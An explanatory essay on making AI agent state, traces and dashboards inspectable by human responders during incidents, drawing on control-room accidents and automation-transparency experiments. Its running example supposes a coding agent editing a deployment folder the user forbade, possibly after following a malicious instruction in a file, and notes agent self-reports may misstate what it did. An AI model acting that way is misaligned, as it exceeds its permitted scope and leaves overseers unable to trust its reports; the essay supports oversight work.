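# Designing AI agent state that human operators can inspect quickly during an incident

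## What an operator needs to know about an agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by using tools in a loop. The model reads a file or runs a command, the result is added to its input, and it picks the next step. A run can last for hundreds of steps with nobody watching. When a run goes wrong, the operator, called the responder once an incident is open, has to diagnose it and decide whether to let it continue, correct it or stop it. To do this, the operator has to work out the agent's state, which is everything that determines what the agent does next. Most engineers see the state through the agent's trace, the time-ordered record of its messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. State and trace overlap, but a responder who confuses them can draw the wrong conclusion.

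During an incident, an operator needs to know what the agent is doing, since when, on whose instruction, what it has changed, what it will do next, and whether the operator can stop it. Suppose a retailer's coding agent is replacing an outdated date library in the billing software, and the user told it early on to leave the deployment settings alone. Around step 400, the agent starts editing files in the deployment folder. A monitoring rule pages the on-call engineer, who has never seen this job, and in ten minutes the next automatic release will pick up whatever is in that folder. She could kill the process at once, but a half-finished change may be worse to release than a finished one, and a second agent started by the first may keep running.

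### The parts of agent state

At each step, the model can take into account only the text in its context window. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* lists the usual contents as system instructions, tool definitions, outside data and the message history. The rest of the agent's state is outside the window. Some of it reaches the model only when something loads it into the window, and some of it, such as permissions, limits what the agent can do whether or not the window contains any text about it.

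| Part of the state | Where it sits | How long it lasts | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | System prompt, user messages, often a project file on disk | The file lasts until someone edits it; the copy in the window may not survive a long job | Yes, as plain text |
| Context window | The agent software assembles it for each call to the model | One step, then the software rebuilds it | Only if the software saves each request, and it may be very long |
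| Stored memory | Note files or a database outside the window | Across sessions, until someone or the agent deletes it | Yes, but the notes alone do not reveal which of them the agent has loaded |
| Plan | A to-do list in the window or in a note file | Until the agent revises it | Sometimes; there may be no written plan |
| Permissions | Agent settings, plus credentials on outside systems | Until someone revokes them | Yes, but scattered over several systems |
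| Pending actions | Queues, background commands, scheduled jobs | Seconds to days | Often only on the system that will run them |
| Running subagents | Separate loops with their own context windows | Until they finish or someone stops them | Only if the software keeps their traces |

The model's weights also determine what happens next. Nobody can read them during an incident, so the responder can identify them only by model name and version number.

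An operator who reads only the main agent's context window sees the summaries its subagents returned but none of the work behind them. Anthropic describes a pattern in which a subagent works through tens of thousands of tokens and returns a summary of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000.

Long jobs outgrow the context window, and the common remedy is compaction, in which the software replaces the older part of the context with a shorter summary, usually written by a model. Docker's agent software does this automatically by default once a session's estimated token count passes 90% of the window. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs but drops redundant tool output, and the agent continues with that summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can lose "subtle but critical context whose importance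 only becomes apparent later".

*Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026) includes the log of a run in which compaction lost information. The agent had to read four long documents, record a note, read four more, record a second note and then write a comparison. Its context held 169,164 tokens before the second batch of reading. After that batch, compaction replaced everything so far with a summary of about 2,783 tokens. A check for six facts found that the summary kept all three that were central to the task and none of the three that came from appendix tables. The summary also listed the second note as outstanding, but the log then shows only two searches and a final answer, with no second note. This is one run of one model, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Still, compaction could easily drop a user's prohibition too, because the user states it once and it has no bearing on the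 work until the agent gets near the forbidden folder.

The trace may still contain information the agent has lost. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plain-text file on the user's machine, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The sample lines in Anthropic's *Session Management* include an identifier, a timestamp and, for replies, a link to the previous message. Suppose the retailer's agent keeps a similar file. The engineer searches it for "deployment", finds the user's prohibition near the top, and concludes that the agent is defying an instruction. But if compaction removed that instruction at step 390, the agent is working without it, and repeating it might be enough. To find out whether the agent still has the instruction, she needs to see the current context window, including the latest summary, rather than the full history.

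Tool-result clearing, a lighter technique, leaves a similar gap. As Isabella He describes it, the technique replaces old tool results with a short placeholder but keeps the record of the call. The agent still has a record that it opened a file, but no longer has the contents.

### Four properties of a record

Whether any of this helps within ten minutes depends on four properties of the record, and a record can easily have one without the others. It is complete if it includes everything that shaped the agent's behaviour, and readable if someone who did not build the agent can follow it. It is accurate about causes if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the action, and quick to search if the responder can find the line they need within seconds.

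Claude Code's session file is largely complete, at least for the messages and tool use of the session it covers. An operator who already knows which word to look for can search it quickly, but reading it is tiring because every event is a line of machine-formatted text. A compaction summary takes a minute to read but leaves out detail by design. The agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it acts, is often the most readable part of the trace, but it may not state what caused the action.

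Accuracy is the hardest property for a responder to judge from the trace alone, because so much of the trace is self-report, the agent's own account of what it did or why. Self-report includes closing messages such as "I only changed the billing code", as well as plans, compaction summaries and whatever a subagent returns. Comparing the deployment folder with its last saved version is an independent measurement, because it examines the affected system directly. Logged tool calls are more reliable than self-report because the agent software writes them, so they don't depend on the model's honesty or memory. However, they show only what the agent requested, not whether the action succeeded. If a command to delete a table timed out, the responder has to check the database to find out whether the table still exists.

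So the engineer can establish by measurement what the agent changed. To work out why, she has to rely on the agent's own explanation and circumstantial evidence, such as a context compaction ten steps before its behaviour changed.

### Situation awareness and the SAT levels

Much of the useful vocabulary for deciding what to show an operator comes from the design of cockpits and control rooms. In 1995 Mica Endsley, an engineer who worked on fighter cockpits, set out a theory of situation awareness with three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what they will do in the near future. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, gives the example of a pilot who sees three enemy aircraft close together, understands from their grouping and position what they are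 probably after, and judges how likely they are to attack. For the engineer on call, perception is noticing the edits in the deployment folder. Comprehension is understanding that they fall outside the job and began just after a compaction. Projection is expecting the agent to reach the release script before the release runs.

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) adapts Endsley's model to displays for military robots. The adapted model, SAT, also has three levels. Level 1 is the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 is its reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 is the outcome it projects, with the likelihood of success and the uncertainty. SAT's levels describe information on a screen, whereas Endsley's describe a person's knowledge, so an operator can understand very little even when the screen shows all three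 SAT levels.

| The responder's question | Awareness it calls for | SAT level that supplies it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is it doing? | Perception | 1: current actions | Latest tool calls, running processes |
| Since when? | Perception | Hardly covered | Timestamps in the trace |
| On whose instruction? | Comprehension | 1 and 2: goals, reasoning | Current context window, set against the user's own messages |
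| What has it changed? | Perception | 1, in part: current state | The affected systems |
| What will it do next? | Projection | 1 and 3: proposed actions, outcomes | Plan, pending actions, subagents |
| Can I stop it? | Projection | None | Permissions, process controls, scheduled jobs |

SAT fits the rows about the past and about control less closely. It was developed around agents that propose a route or plan and operators who accept or override it, so its levels emphasize what the agent intends. Chen and colleagues also want interfaces to let operators redirect the automation, which they call directability, but they list it separately from the three levels.

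Chen and colleagues also allow for leaving out a level, suggesting that the proposed action and its projected outcome may be enough to decide on when time is short. That seems right for approving a plan. It is more doubtful for an agent that has departed from its instructions, because the projection is then one more self-report, and the choice between correcting the agent and stopping it depends partly on why it strayed. However, Chen and colleagues expected workload, the mental effort a task demands, to rise with the amount of information on the screen. Experiments on whether extra levels help have had mixed results. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, found no significant difference in awareness between three versions of a display.

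### Measuring awareness

Asking people how well they understood the situation is an easy but poor way to find out whether a display works. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, reports that self-ratings mostly do not correlate with tests of what people knew, and attributes this to the ratings reflecting confidence and workload. People whose task went well also tend to rate their awareness favourably even when it was low.

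The best-validated alternative is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the displays and asks the operator about the situation. With the retailer's agent, the experimenter might stop after step 412 and ask which folders the agent has written to in the last 20 steps, which message those edits are based on, and which command is next in the queue. The questions have to cover the whole situation, because operators who learn to expect only questions about files will watch the files and neglect the rest. The experimenter should check the answers against the file system and the saved requests, never against the agent's own report.

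One analysis in *Measuring Situation Awareness* covers 152 studies in which researchers expected awareness to differ between conditions. SAGAT detected the difference in 85.5% of them, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used the method as intended. The Situation Present Assessment Method, in which participants answer questions while the task continues and the displays stay visible, had a detection rate of 64%. These figures depend on the researchers' expectations being right, since a mistaken hypothesis counts as a failure of the test. Evidence on SAGAT's reliability is thinner and less consistent. SAGAT also can't be used during a live incident because it requires freezing the task, so a team that wants to use it has to run drills.

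An operator who understands a situation may still respond to it badly. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance. Tests of a display therefore need to measure operators' decisions as well as their awareness.

### Hits, false alarms and bias

Signal detection theory, the usual tool for studying decisions, measures how well people tell right from wrong separately from how inclined they are to say yes. A single accuracy score mixes the two. Chen and colleagues apply the theory to an operator who accepts or overrides an agent. Accepting a correct suggestion is a hit, and overriding it is a miss. Accepting a wrong suggestion is a false alarm, and overriding it is a correct rejection. Appropriate reliance means many hits and many correct rejections. The labels usually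 flip in studies where researchers plant errors and ask people to find them, so that a caught error is a hit.

Suppose engineers review an agent's steps on a plain display, and they accept 69% of the correct steps and 31% of the wrong ones. A new display adds a fluent explanation to every step. Now they accept 84% of the correct steps and 50% of the wrong ones. The standard measure of discrimination is

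d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For the plain display this is 0.50 − (−0.50), or about 1.0. For the new one it is 0.99 − 0, again about 1.0. The engineers are no better at telling good steps from bad. What has moved is their bias, the general readiness to accept: the measure c, which is minus half the sum of the same two z values, goes from 0 to about −0.5, and a negative value means a leaning towards yes.

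An ordinary accuracy score would hide this. If the agent gets 900 of 1,000 steps right, engineers with the plain display judge 690 steps correctly (621 good steps accepted, 69 bad ones rejected). With the explanations, they judge 806 correctly (756 and 50). Accuracy rises from 69% to 81%, but the number of wrong steps accepted also rises, from 31 to 50. A team that tested the new display only on steps the agent got right would see the gain but not the additional errors.

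## Three Mile Island: an indicator that showed the command and not the valve

Control-room designers learned from accidents to separate a command from its effect, long before experiments on agent displays. The best-known case is Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, its second reactor lost cooling water for more than two hours through a valve that the crew thought had closed, and part of the core melted. *Three Mile Island Accident*, a short history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), ranks it as the most serious accident in US commercial nuclear power, although the small releases of radioactivity had no detectable effect on health.

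The reactor heated water under such high pressure that it stayed liquid. In the steam generators, that water boiled a separate supply, the feedwater, into steam that drove the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, part water and part steam, controlled the pressure in the reactor. A relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened automatically when the pressure rose too high and closed when it fell again. If the relief valve stuck open, the operators could stop the leak by closing a backup, the block valve.

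### The first two hours

Edward Frederick and Craig Faust were on duty in the control room when the feedwater pumps stopped, 36 seconds after 4 a.m. At first the plant reacted as its designers intended. The turbine shut down, the pressure rose, the relief valve opened, and after eight seconds control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. The core still gave off about 6% of its earlier heat, so it needed water to cool it. Thirteen seconds in, the pressure had dropped far enough for the relief valve to close, but the valve stuck open.

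The panel light for this valve depended on the electric power that opened it. When the power went off, the light went out, and the crew concluded that the valve had shut. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* points out that the light showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close. The crew trusted the light and paid little attention to other signs.

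A similar gap appeared a second later. Emergency pumps had started to replace the lost feedwater, and an operator noted that they were running, but a closed valve on each of the two lines kept the water from reaching the steam generators. This time two lights on the panel showed the valves' true positions, but a yellow maintenance tag covered one, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. Faust found the closed valves eight minutes into the accident and opened them. The delay did not significantly affect the outcome, but it added to the confusion while water was escaping elsewhere.

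The crew's most damaging mistake came from relying on a gauge that worked. No instrument measured how much water covered the core, so they judged the supply by the water level in the pressurizer, which was rising. About two minutes into the accident, falling pressure automatically started two large emergency pumps, which forced around 1,000 gallons a minute into the reactor. The operators had learned in training never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because the pressure then becomes hard to control. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, Frederick turned off one and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

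Soon afterwards the pressure was so low that water in the reactor began to boil. The steam pushed water out of the reactor and up into the pressurizer, so the gauge reading kept rising as the core lost its cooling. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged, even with the relief valve stuck open, if the crew had left the emergency pumps alone.

Over the next hour and a half the crew had several other signs of a leak.

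| Time | Sign | The crew's response | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | The drain pipe from the relief valve reached 285°F; one procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve | Put it down to leftover heat; the pipe usually ran hot because of a small leak | Steam and water were flowing through the open valve |
| 4:11 | Alarm for high water in the sump of the reactor building | Stopped the sump pumps around 4:39, not knowing where the water came from | Water from the relief valve had overfilled its drain tank |
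| 4:20 | High neutron count in the core | Did not recognize its meaning | Steam bubbles had formed in the core |
| Soon after 5:00 | The four main coolant pumps shook violently | Feared damage and had stopped all four by 5:41 | The pumps were moving steam as well as water |

George Kunder, the superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 and found a very high pressurizer level with low pressure, a combination he had never seen. Shortly after 6 a.m., on a conference call, an engineer from the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, asked whether the block valve was shut. The crew closed it at 6:22, two hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve had opened. It remains unclear who prompted this. Frederick testified once that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing the valve, and another time that the crew could think of nothing else to try. By then the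 water had dropped below the top of the core, and almost another hour passed before anyone turned the emergency pumps back up.

### A hundred alarms and a late printer

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the crew could not suppress the unimportant ones. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," Faust told the Commission. An operator has to give each alarm some attention to know whether it matters. A reactor shutdown itself moves many readings out of their normal range, and the resulting alarms make the few that point to a fault harder to notice.

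A computer also printed the alarms on paper. The Kemeny Commission found that the printer ran more than an hour behind events, and that at one point it jammed and lost information. A printer falls behind like this when alarms arrive faster than it can print them. If they arrive three times as fast, then after 90 minutes it is printing the alarms from minute 30, and the newest alarm, which the crew probably needs most, prints last. Even without the jam, a complete record printed this late would have been useless to the people at the panel. Investigators later had good data from a different device, a recorder that Babcock & Wilcox had installed for the plant's start-up and never removed.

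Agent traces appear on screen at once, but the person reading them can still fall behind. If an agent takes a step every five seconds and each takes 15 seconds to read, a responder who starts at the beginning falls behind at the same rate as the printer in the example. Starting from the newest step avoids the lag, but the responder then misses whatever first made the agent go wrong.

### Limits on alarms per operator

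The process industries later quantified how many alarms one person can handle. The two main documents are EEMUA 191, a guide first published in 1999 by a British association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, a standard from 2009. Both are still in use, and EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is the guide's fourth edition. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) draws on both to define an alarm flood as more alarms than an operator can effectively manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The lower threshold keeps the plant from switching in and out of flood status when the rate hovers around ten.

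Plants commonly track their alarm systems against targets like these:

| Measure, for each operator | Target | Level that calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | 1 to 2 | More than 3 |
| Average alarms in a day | Fewer than 288 | More than 432 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 10 |
| Share of time in flood | Under 1% | Over 5% |

The figures come from an article in the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, reprinted by Emerson, a supplier of control systems. The article describes such targets as based on the standards and often copied directly from them. ABB, another supplier, quotes a stricter figure for steady operation from the EEMUA 191 guide, less than one alarm in ten minutes. For the first ten minutes after a major upset, it quotes a limit of fewer than ten alarms. The guide also sets the share of alarms at each priority, with 5%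 high, 15% medium and the rest low. In a flood of 100 alarms with those shares, the crew would have about five to look at first.

The explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 shows how far an emergency can exceed these limits. According to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary by Britain's safety regulator, HSE, a control valve was shut when the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up in the plant until it overfilled the flare system, which burns off waste gas, and a pipe broke. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms.

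That is one alarm every 2.4 seconds, or 250 in ten minutes, which is 25 times the flood threshold for one operator. If the two operators shared the alarms equally, each still received more than 12 times the threshold. At the target rate, one operator would receive 275 alarms over almost a day. The refinery was not breaking these limits, because they did not yet exist in 1994, but no plausible threshold would have allowed an alarm rate this high.

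As at Three Mile Island, the displays at Milford Haven misled operators about a valve's position and flooded them with alarms that made the mistake harder to catch. HSE also criticizes the control-room graphics for giving no overview of the process. An overview that compared the flow into a vessel with the flow out of it might have revealed that the valve was shut, whatever its indicator showed. Apart from the display faults, the refinery also tried to keep the unit running when it should have shut it down.

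A plant can meet an alarm limit and still leave its operators badly informed. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that meeting EEMUA 191 may mean cutting alarms tenfold, and that organizations struggle to do this without harming situation awareness. At Three Mile Island, cutting 100 alarms to ten would have helped only if the ten had included the alarm for water in the sump.

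Nuclear regulators also tried to decide which information operators needed first. After the accident, the NRC required plants to review their control rooms and install a safety parameter display system, which gathers the few readings that indicate whether the reactor is safe. *Experience in the review of utility control room design review* traces both requirements to the investigations that followed the accident. Under the NRC's *Task I.D*, each plant could negotiate its schedule for the wider set of improvements, but the staff said that this display in particular should not wait.

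### What carries over to agent displays

One lesson from these accidents is to show a command's measured effect beside the command. Suppose the engineer on call at the retailer presses a stop button, and her dashboard changes to "stopped" as soon as it sends the signal. If a background process the agent started is still running, the dashboard has the same fault as the relief valve's light. A better status line would read "stop sent 14:02:10; one process still running at 14:02:15". The second timestamp matters because an old measurement can mislead her as badly as a command. For file edits, the dashboard could show the agent's write request next to the folder's current contents.

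The display also has to show the right thing. The pressurizer gauge correctly showed the water level in the pressurizer, but the crew mistook this for the water level in the reactor. A coding agent's passing tests could mislead a responder in a similar way. They may be good evidence that the billing code works, but they don't show what the agent did to the deployment folder.

The other practice is to rank what the operator sees. With ten minutes until the next release, the engineer should first see the running processes, the changes outside the permitted folders and the time of that release. Several hundred routine file reads can stay a click away. A team has to settle this ranking before an incident, and it may guess wrong about which failures to expect. The Kemeny Commission suspected that the control room was suited to large pipe breaks, which leave operators little time to act, and that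 its designers had neglected slow leaks. So the responder also needs a way to search the full record, in case the ranking leaves out something important.

Neither accident proves that these practices work, because nobody could rerun it with a better panel. Simulator experiments with licensed crews, covered later, allow that comparison.

### Training and procedures

A better panel alone might not have prevented the accident. Some investigations of Three Mile Island blamed operator error, and the Kemeny Commission agreed that the operators' actions had turned an incident into a serious accident. But the Commission also looked for the causes of those actions and put training first, calling it "greatly deficient" for paying too little attention to serious accidents. It also found the procedures so confusing that a reader could think they called for the steps the crew took. The procedure for a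 stuck-open relief valve did not state that the reactor would keep losing coolant until someone closed the block valve.

A similar failure had already given a clear warning in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency pumps, apparently because of the rising level. The mistake did no serious harm because the plant was running at only 9% power and the crew closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox then wrote a memorandum urging the company to send operators clear instructions. It had led to no new instructions by the time of the accident at Three Mile Island 13 months later.

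Training seems the better explanation for the decision to cut back the emergency pumps. The crew could see both the water level and the pressure, and acted on the level because they had learned to worry about it. Senior staff who arrived later were also slow to recognize the damage, which makes it hard to blame two individuals. A better display could still have helped. As the Kemeny Commission noted, the panel showed pressure and temperature, but no instrument showed directly that together they meant the water was turning to steam.

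For the relief valve, the display seems more important than training. The crew had a written temperature limit for the drain pipe, but the pipe had run hot for so long that they had stopped treating high readings as a warning. More training might have overcome that habit, but with a sensor on the valve, the crew would not have needed to infer its position from the pipe's temperature. A team that runs agents faces the same problem if its monitoring rules raise alerts on most normal jobs, because the engineer on call will learn to dismiss them. She needs both a good screen and practice in stopping an agent and checking the result.

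### No gauge for purpose

The comparison with a control room fails when the responder asks why the agent is acting as it is. A relief valve has one position at any moment, and an engineer can fit a sensor to measure it. Much of an agent's state can be measured in the same way, such as whether a process is running or whether a file matches its last saved version. But no instrument can measure an agent's purpose, and an agent may not always have a single purpose.

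The agent's edits to the retailer's deployment folder could have different causes. The agent may have lost the user's prohibition during compaction. It may still have the prohibition in its context but treat the edits as a necessary part of replacing the date library. Or it may be following a malicious instruction in a file it read. All three would produce the same edits, at least for a while. The agent's explanation is a self-report, so it might be wrong in the same way the panel light was.

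Engineers can calculate from pressure and temperature whether water will boil, but nobody has a comparable rule for inferring an agent's purpose from its tool calls. An operator could narrow the possibilities by repeating the user's instruction and watching whether the edits stop, but an agent that stops when reminded may have forgotten the instruction or may have been ignoring it.

The measurements alone are still enough to justify stopping the agent, because they show it writing to a folder the user told it not to touch. The engineer needs to know why it wrote there only if she wants to correct it and let it finish the job.

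## Experiments with operators of uninhabited vehicles

Automation transparency means showing operators an automated system's actions, reasons and expected outcomes. Psychologists can test its effects by giving many people the same task and changing only the display. Much of their research on transparency uses simulated uninhabited vehicles (aircraft, boats and ground robots with nobody on board). One operator may have to manage several vehicles, so software suggests which one to send, and the operator accepts or overrides the suggestion.

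In most of these experiments, more transparent displays helped people use the software's advice, mainly by getting them to accept good advice more often. The displays helped much less with catching bad advice, which a responder needs to do during an incident.

### The standard task

A laboratory at the University of Western Australia has used one version of the task in a series of experiments. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) describes it in full. On each mission, the participant sees a map with a search area and two vehicles. A decision aid called the Recommender proposes one vehicle as Plan A, and the participant either accepts it or chooses the other, Plan B. The better vehicle depends on scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle. Lower scores are better, but the importance of each changes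 from mission to mission. Conditions along a route, such as rain, can also raise or lower a score.

In this experiment, 131 students each completed 200 missions of up to 25 seconds each. The aid recommended the wrong vehicle in a quarter of the missions, because it had missed a condition on a route or miscalculated its effect. Each student did half the missions with a low-transparency display and half with a high-transparency one.

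| What the screen shows | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Map with both routes, original scores and conditions | Yes | Yes |
| How much weight the aid gives each score | Yes | Yes |
| Which vehicle the aid rates better on each score | No | Yes |
| The aid's final figure for each score | No | Yes |
| Which conditions the aid counted, and what each added or subtracted | No | Yes |

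The low version corresponds roughly to SAT level 1, and the high version to all three levels.

Suppose travel time makes up 80% of the decision. A drone needs 20 minutes and a boat 24, but rain on the drone's route adds eight minutes, so the boat is the better choice. If the aid doesn't account for the rain, it recommends the drone. With low transparency, the participant has to work out the answer from the map. With high transparency, a chart shows a 20-minute bar for the drone with no rain symbol above it, so the participant can find the mistake by comparing the chart with the map.

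In 10% of the missions where the aid recommended the right vehicle, it had still made an error too small to change the recommendation. Participants therefore had to judge whether an error mattered instead of rejecting any plan that contained one. An engineer has to make the same judgment when she reads a trace full of failed commands and retries.

### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

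Early experiments with tasks of this kind gave different results for accuracy. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) compared three levels of transparency. Accuracy, trust and usability ratings rose with transparency, while decision time and workload did not increase. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) compared two levels and found no gain in accuracy and no change in workload, although participants with the more transparent display checked the advice less often. Financial risk had a clearer effect than transparency in that study. When a mistake would cost participants more of their bonus, they checked more and rejected more of the wrong recommendations.

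Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft found a clear benefit from transparency. They report effects as partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor explains after excluding the variation explained by other factors. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large. With the high-transparency display, participants accepted more of the right recommendations (hits, 0.34) and were better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones (d′, 0.16). They also decided faster (0.09) and rated their workload lower (0.07). But they did not reject wrong recommendations more often, and their bias towards agreeing with the aid was stronger (0.18).

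People became better at telling right plans from wrong ones without rejecting more wrong ones, which can happen when they also become readier to agree. Suppose they accept 75% of the right plans and reject 60% of the wrong ones, and a new display raises the first figure to 85% without changing the second. Then d′ rises from about 0.93 to 1.29, while c, the measure of bias, falls from about −0.21 to −0.39, a shift toward accepting plans. With the same rise in d′ and no change in c, they would have rejected more wrong plans as well.

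The same pattern appears across the laboratory's work. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) pooled six of its experiments in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* and found that, on average, high transparency increased hits and d′, sped up decisions and reduced workload, but did not improve the rejection of wrong advice. In an experiment outside that pool, however, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021, as described by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft) found that participants with more transparency rejected fewer wrong recommendations and had lower d′.

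Missing information probably doesn't explain these failures, because the high-transparency display in the Western Australian task contains the evidence of each error. Participants have to compare that evidence with the map, and they seem to do this more when they expect the aid to fail. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, participants knew before each block of missions how reliable the aid would be. High transparency helped them reject wrong advice when they expected an unreliable aid, but not when they expected a reliable one.

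This is mildly encouraging for incident response. An engineer responding to an automated alert already suspects the agent, so she may read the display more critically than someone supervising a routine job. That advantage could disappear if most alerts are false alarms.

Warnings have been of limited use. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft gave half their participants a label with each recommendation that described the aid as "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and taught them that these meant 90% and 60%. When the aid was less confident, participants rejected more wrong advice, but they also rejected more right advice and took longer. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong, measured by d′, did not change. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) describes a more direct warning, a message that told participants to take their time and check the display carefully when they trusted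 the aid too much or too little. The messages did not improve accuracy. An agent dashboard that only warns operators to "review carefully" may not improve their accuracy either.

### Information with and without a recommendation

People might read a display less closely if it also recommends a choice. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested this by separating the information from the recommendation. They assigned each of 142 students to see no additional information, a medium amount or a high amount. The medium display showed the system's final figure for each score, and the high display also showed how the system had calculated it. Every student did 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without, with up to a minute for each mission.

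Students chose the right vehicle 89% of the time with the aid's recommendations and 85% without them, and their correct decisions took 16.1 seconds with recommendations and 17.4 without. The aid was right on 82.5% of missions, so students who always followed it would have done worse than students working without it.

After each mission, students who had additional information also judged whether it was accurate. They were right 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% with one. The difference is statistically significant and fits the idea that recommendations discourage checking, but one percentage point would rarely matter in practice. Still, these students knew the question was coming and learned afterwards whether they had answered correctly. An engineer who never has to say whether a summary is accurate might check it much less.

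Additional information improved the choice of vehicle only when a recommendation came with it, so withholding the recommendation did not make the information more useful. The apparent advantage of including a recommendation is tentative, because the benefit of the information did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

The amount of information had a less obvious effect on speed and workload:

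| Additional information | Time for a correct decision | Workload, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 seconds | 51.3 |
| Medium: final figures only | 19.9 seconds | 59.3 |
| High: final figures and how the system reached them | 15.7 seconds | 52.9 |

Students were faster with the fuller display than with the medium one. Gegoff and colleagues attribute this to its simple symbols. Another likely reason is that checking a bare total requires repeating the calculation, while a missing rain symbol is visible at a glance. An agent's summary such as "no files changed outside the billing code" has a similar problem, because the engineer has to search the folders herself to check it. A list of the changed folders, taken from the file system, contains more information but takes less work to verify.

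### Time pressure

*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (Tatasciore and Loft, 2024) reports the experiment closest to the conditions of an incident. It tested whether a more transparent display protects people from the effects of time pressure. Participants did the standard task with lower or higher transparency and had to decide after either 25 or 12 seconds.

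Under high time pressure, participants used the aid less accurately and rated their workload higher. More transparent displays improved accuracy and raised ratings of trust and usability, but they did not reduce the effect of time pressure on accuracy or rated workload.

To illustrate with invented scores, suppose people with 25 seconds have a d′ of 1.6 on the plainer display and 1.9 on the more transparent one, while people with 12 seconds have 1.1 and 1.4. The more transparent display raises d′ by 0.3 at either time limit, and the shorter limit lowers it by 0.5 on either display. People with the more transparent display and 12 seconds therefore still do worse than people with the plainer display and 25 seconds. If transparency had protected people from time pressure, the shorter limit would have lowered d′ less on the more transparent display.

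When Tatasciore and colleagues planned their later experiments, they used a transparency benefit of d = 0.43 from the laboratory's earlier work. Cohen's d expresses a difference in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. It is therefore reasonable to expect a small-to-medium gain from this type of display, which is useful but not large enough for a team to assume that it cancels out the harm from hurrying.

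The gain under time pressure had the same weakness as in the other experiments. According to a review of the laboratory's results by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, it came more from accepting right advice than from rejecting wrong advice, and participants became more inclined to agree with the aid. Transparency also did not lower participants' workload, although it had in the 2024 experiment with 131 students.

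Tatasciore and Loft suggest that time pressure affects how people process transparent information. This is plausible given the times in the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, where students who had a recommendation and a full minute took about 16 seconds on average to reach a correct decision. A 12-second limit therefore probably interrupts many people before they would normally have finished. A display can make the evidence quicker to read, but the operator still has to compare it with the map.

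Dividing attention has a similar effect. In another of the laboratory's experiments, participants were less accurate when they also had to do a second, unautomated task, and transparency did not make up for the loss. A responder who is also answering colleagues' messages has both problems.

The engineer at the retailer has ten minutes rather than 12 seconds, but the agent has taken about 400 steps, so reading them all would leave her about 1.5 seconds for each. A better screen would help her, but she might gain more by first pausing the agent or postponing the next release, because either would reduce the time pressure. A team could put those controls beside the explanation of what the agent is doing, so that she can get more time without finishing her diagnosis first.

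### Letting operators choose, and learning the display

Extra detail may help in some cases and only take time in others, so operators could decide when they want it. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students. The aid was right on 80% of missions. In one condition, participants could choose between low and high transparency on each mission, while the researchers fixed the level in the others.

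Participants chose high transparency on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it caused no delay and added little clutter. In the first experiment, 16% of participants never chose it, and in the second, 24% never did. Participants used it more on missions they had rated as difficult, but not on missions where a mistake would cost them more money. Being able to choose did not improve accuracy over either fixed display, and in the first experiment it raised workload.

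This weakens the case for hiding important evidence behind a button. An engineer who opens the details only when a case looks difficult will skip them when an agent's mistake looks routine. Edits to a deployment folder could easily look routine to someone who has never seen the job. Evidence that contradicts the agent's account should probably appear without a click, even if the rest of the trace stays hidden.

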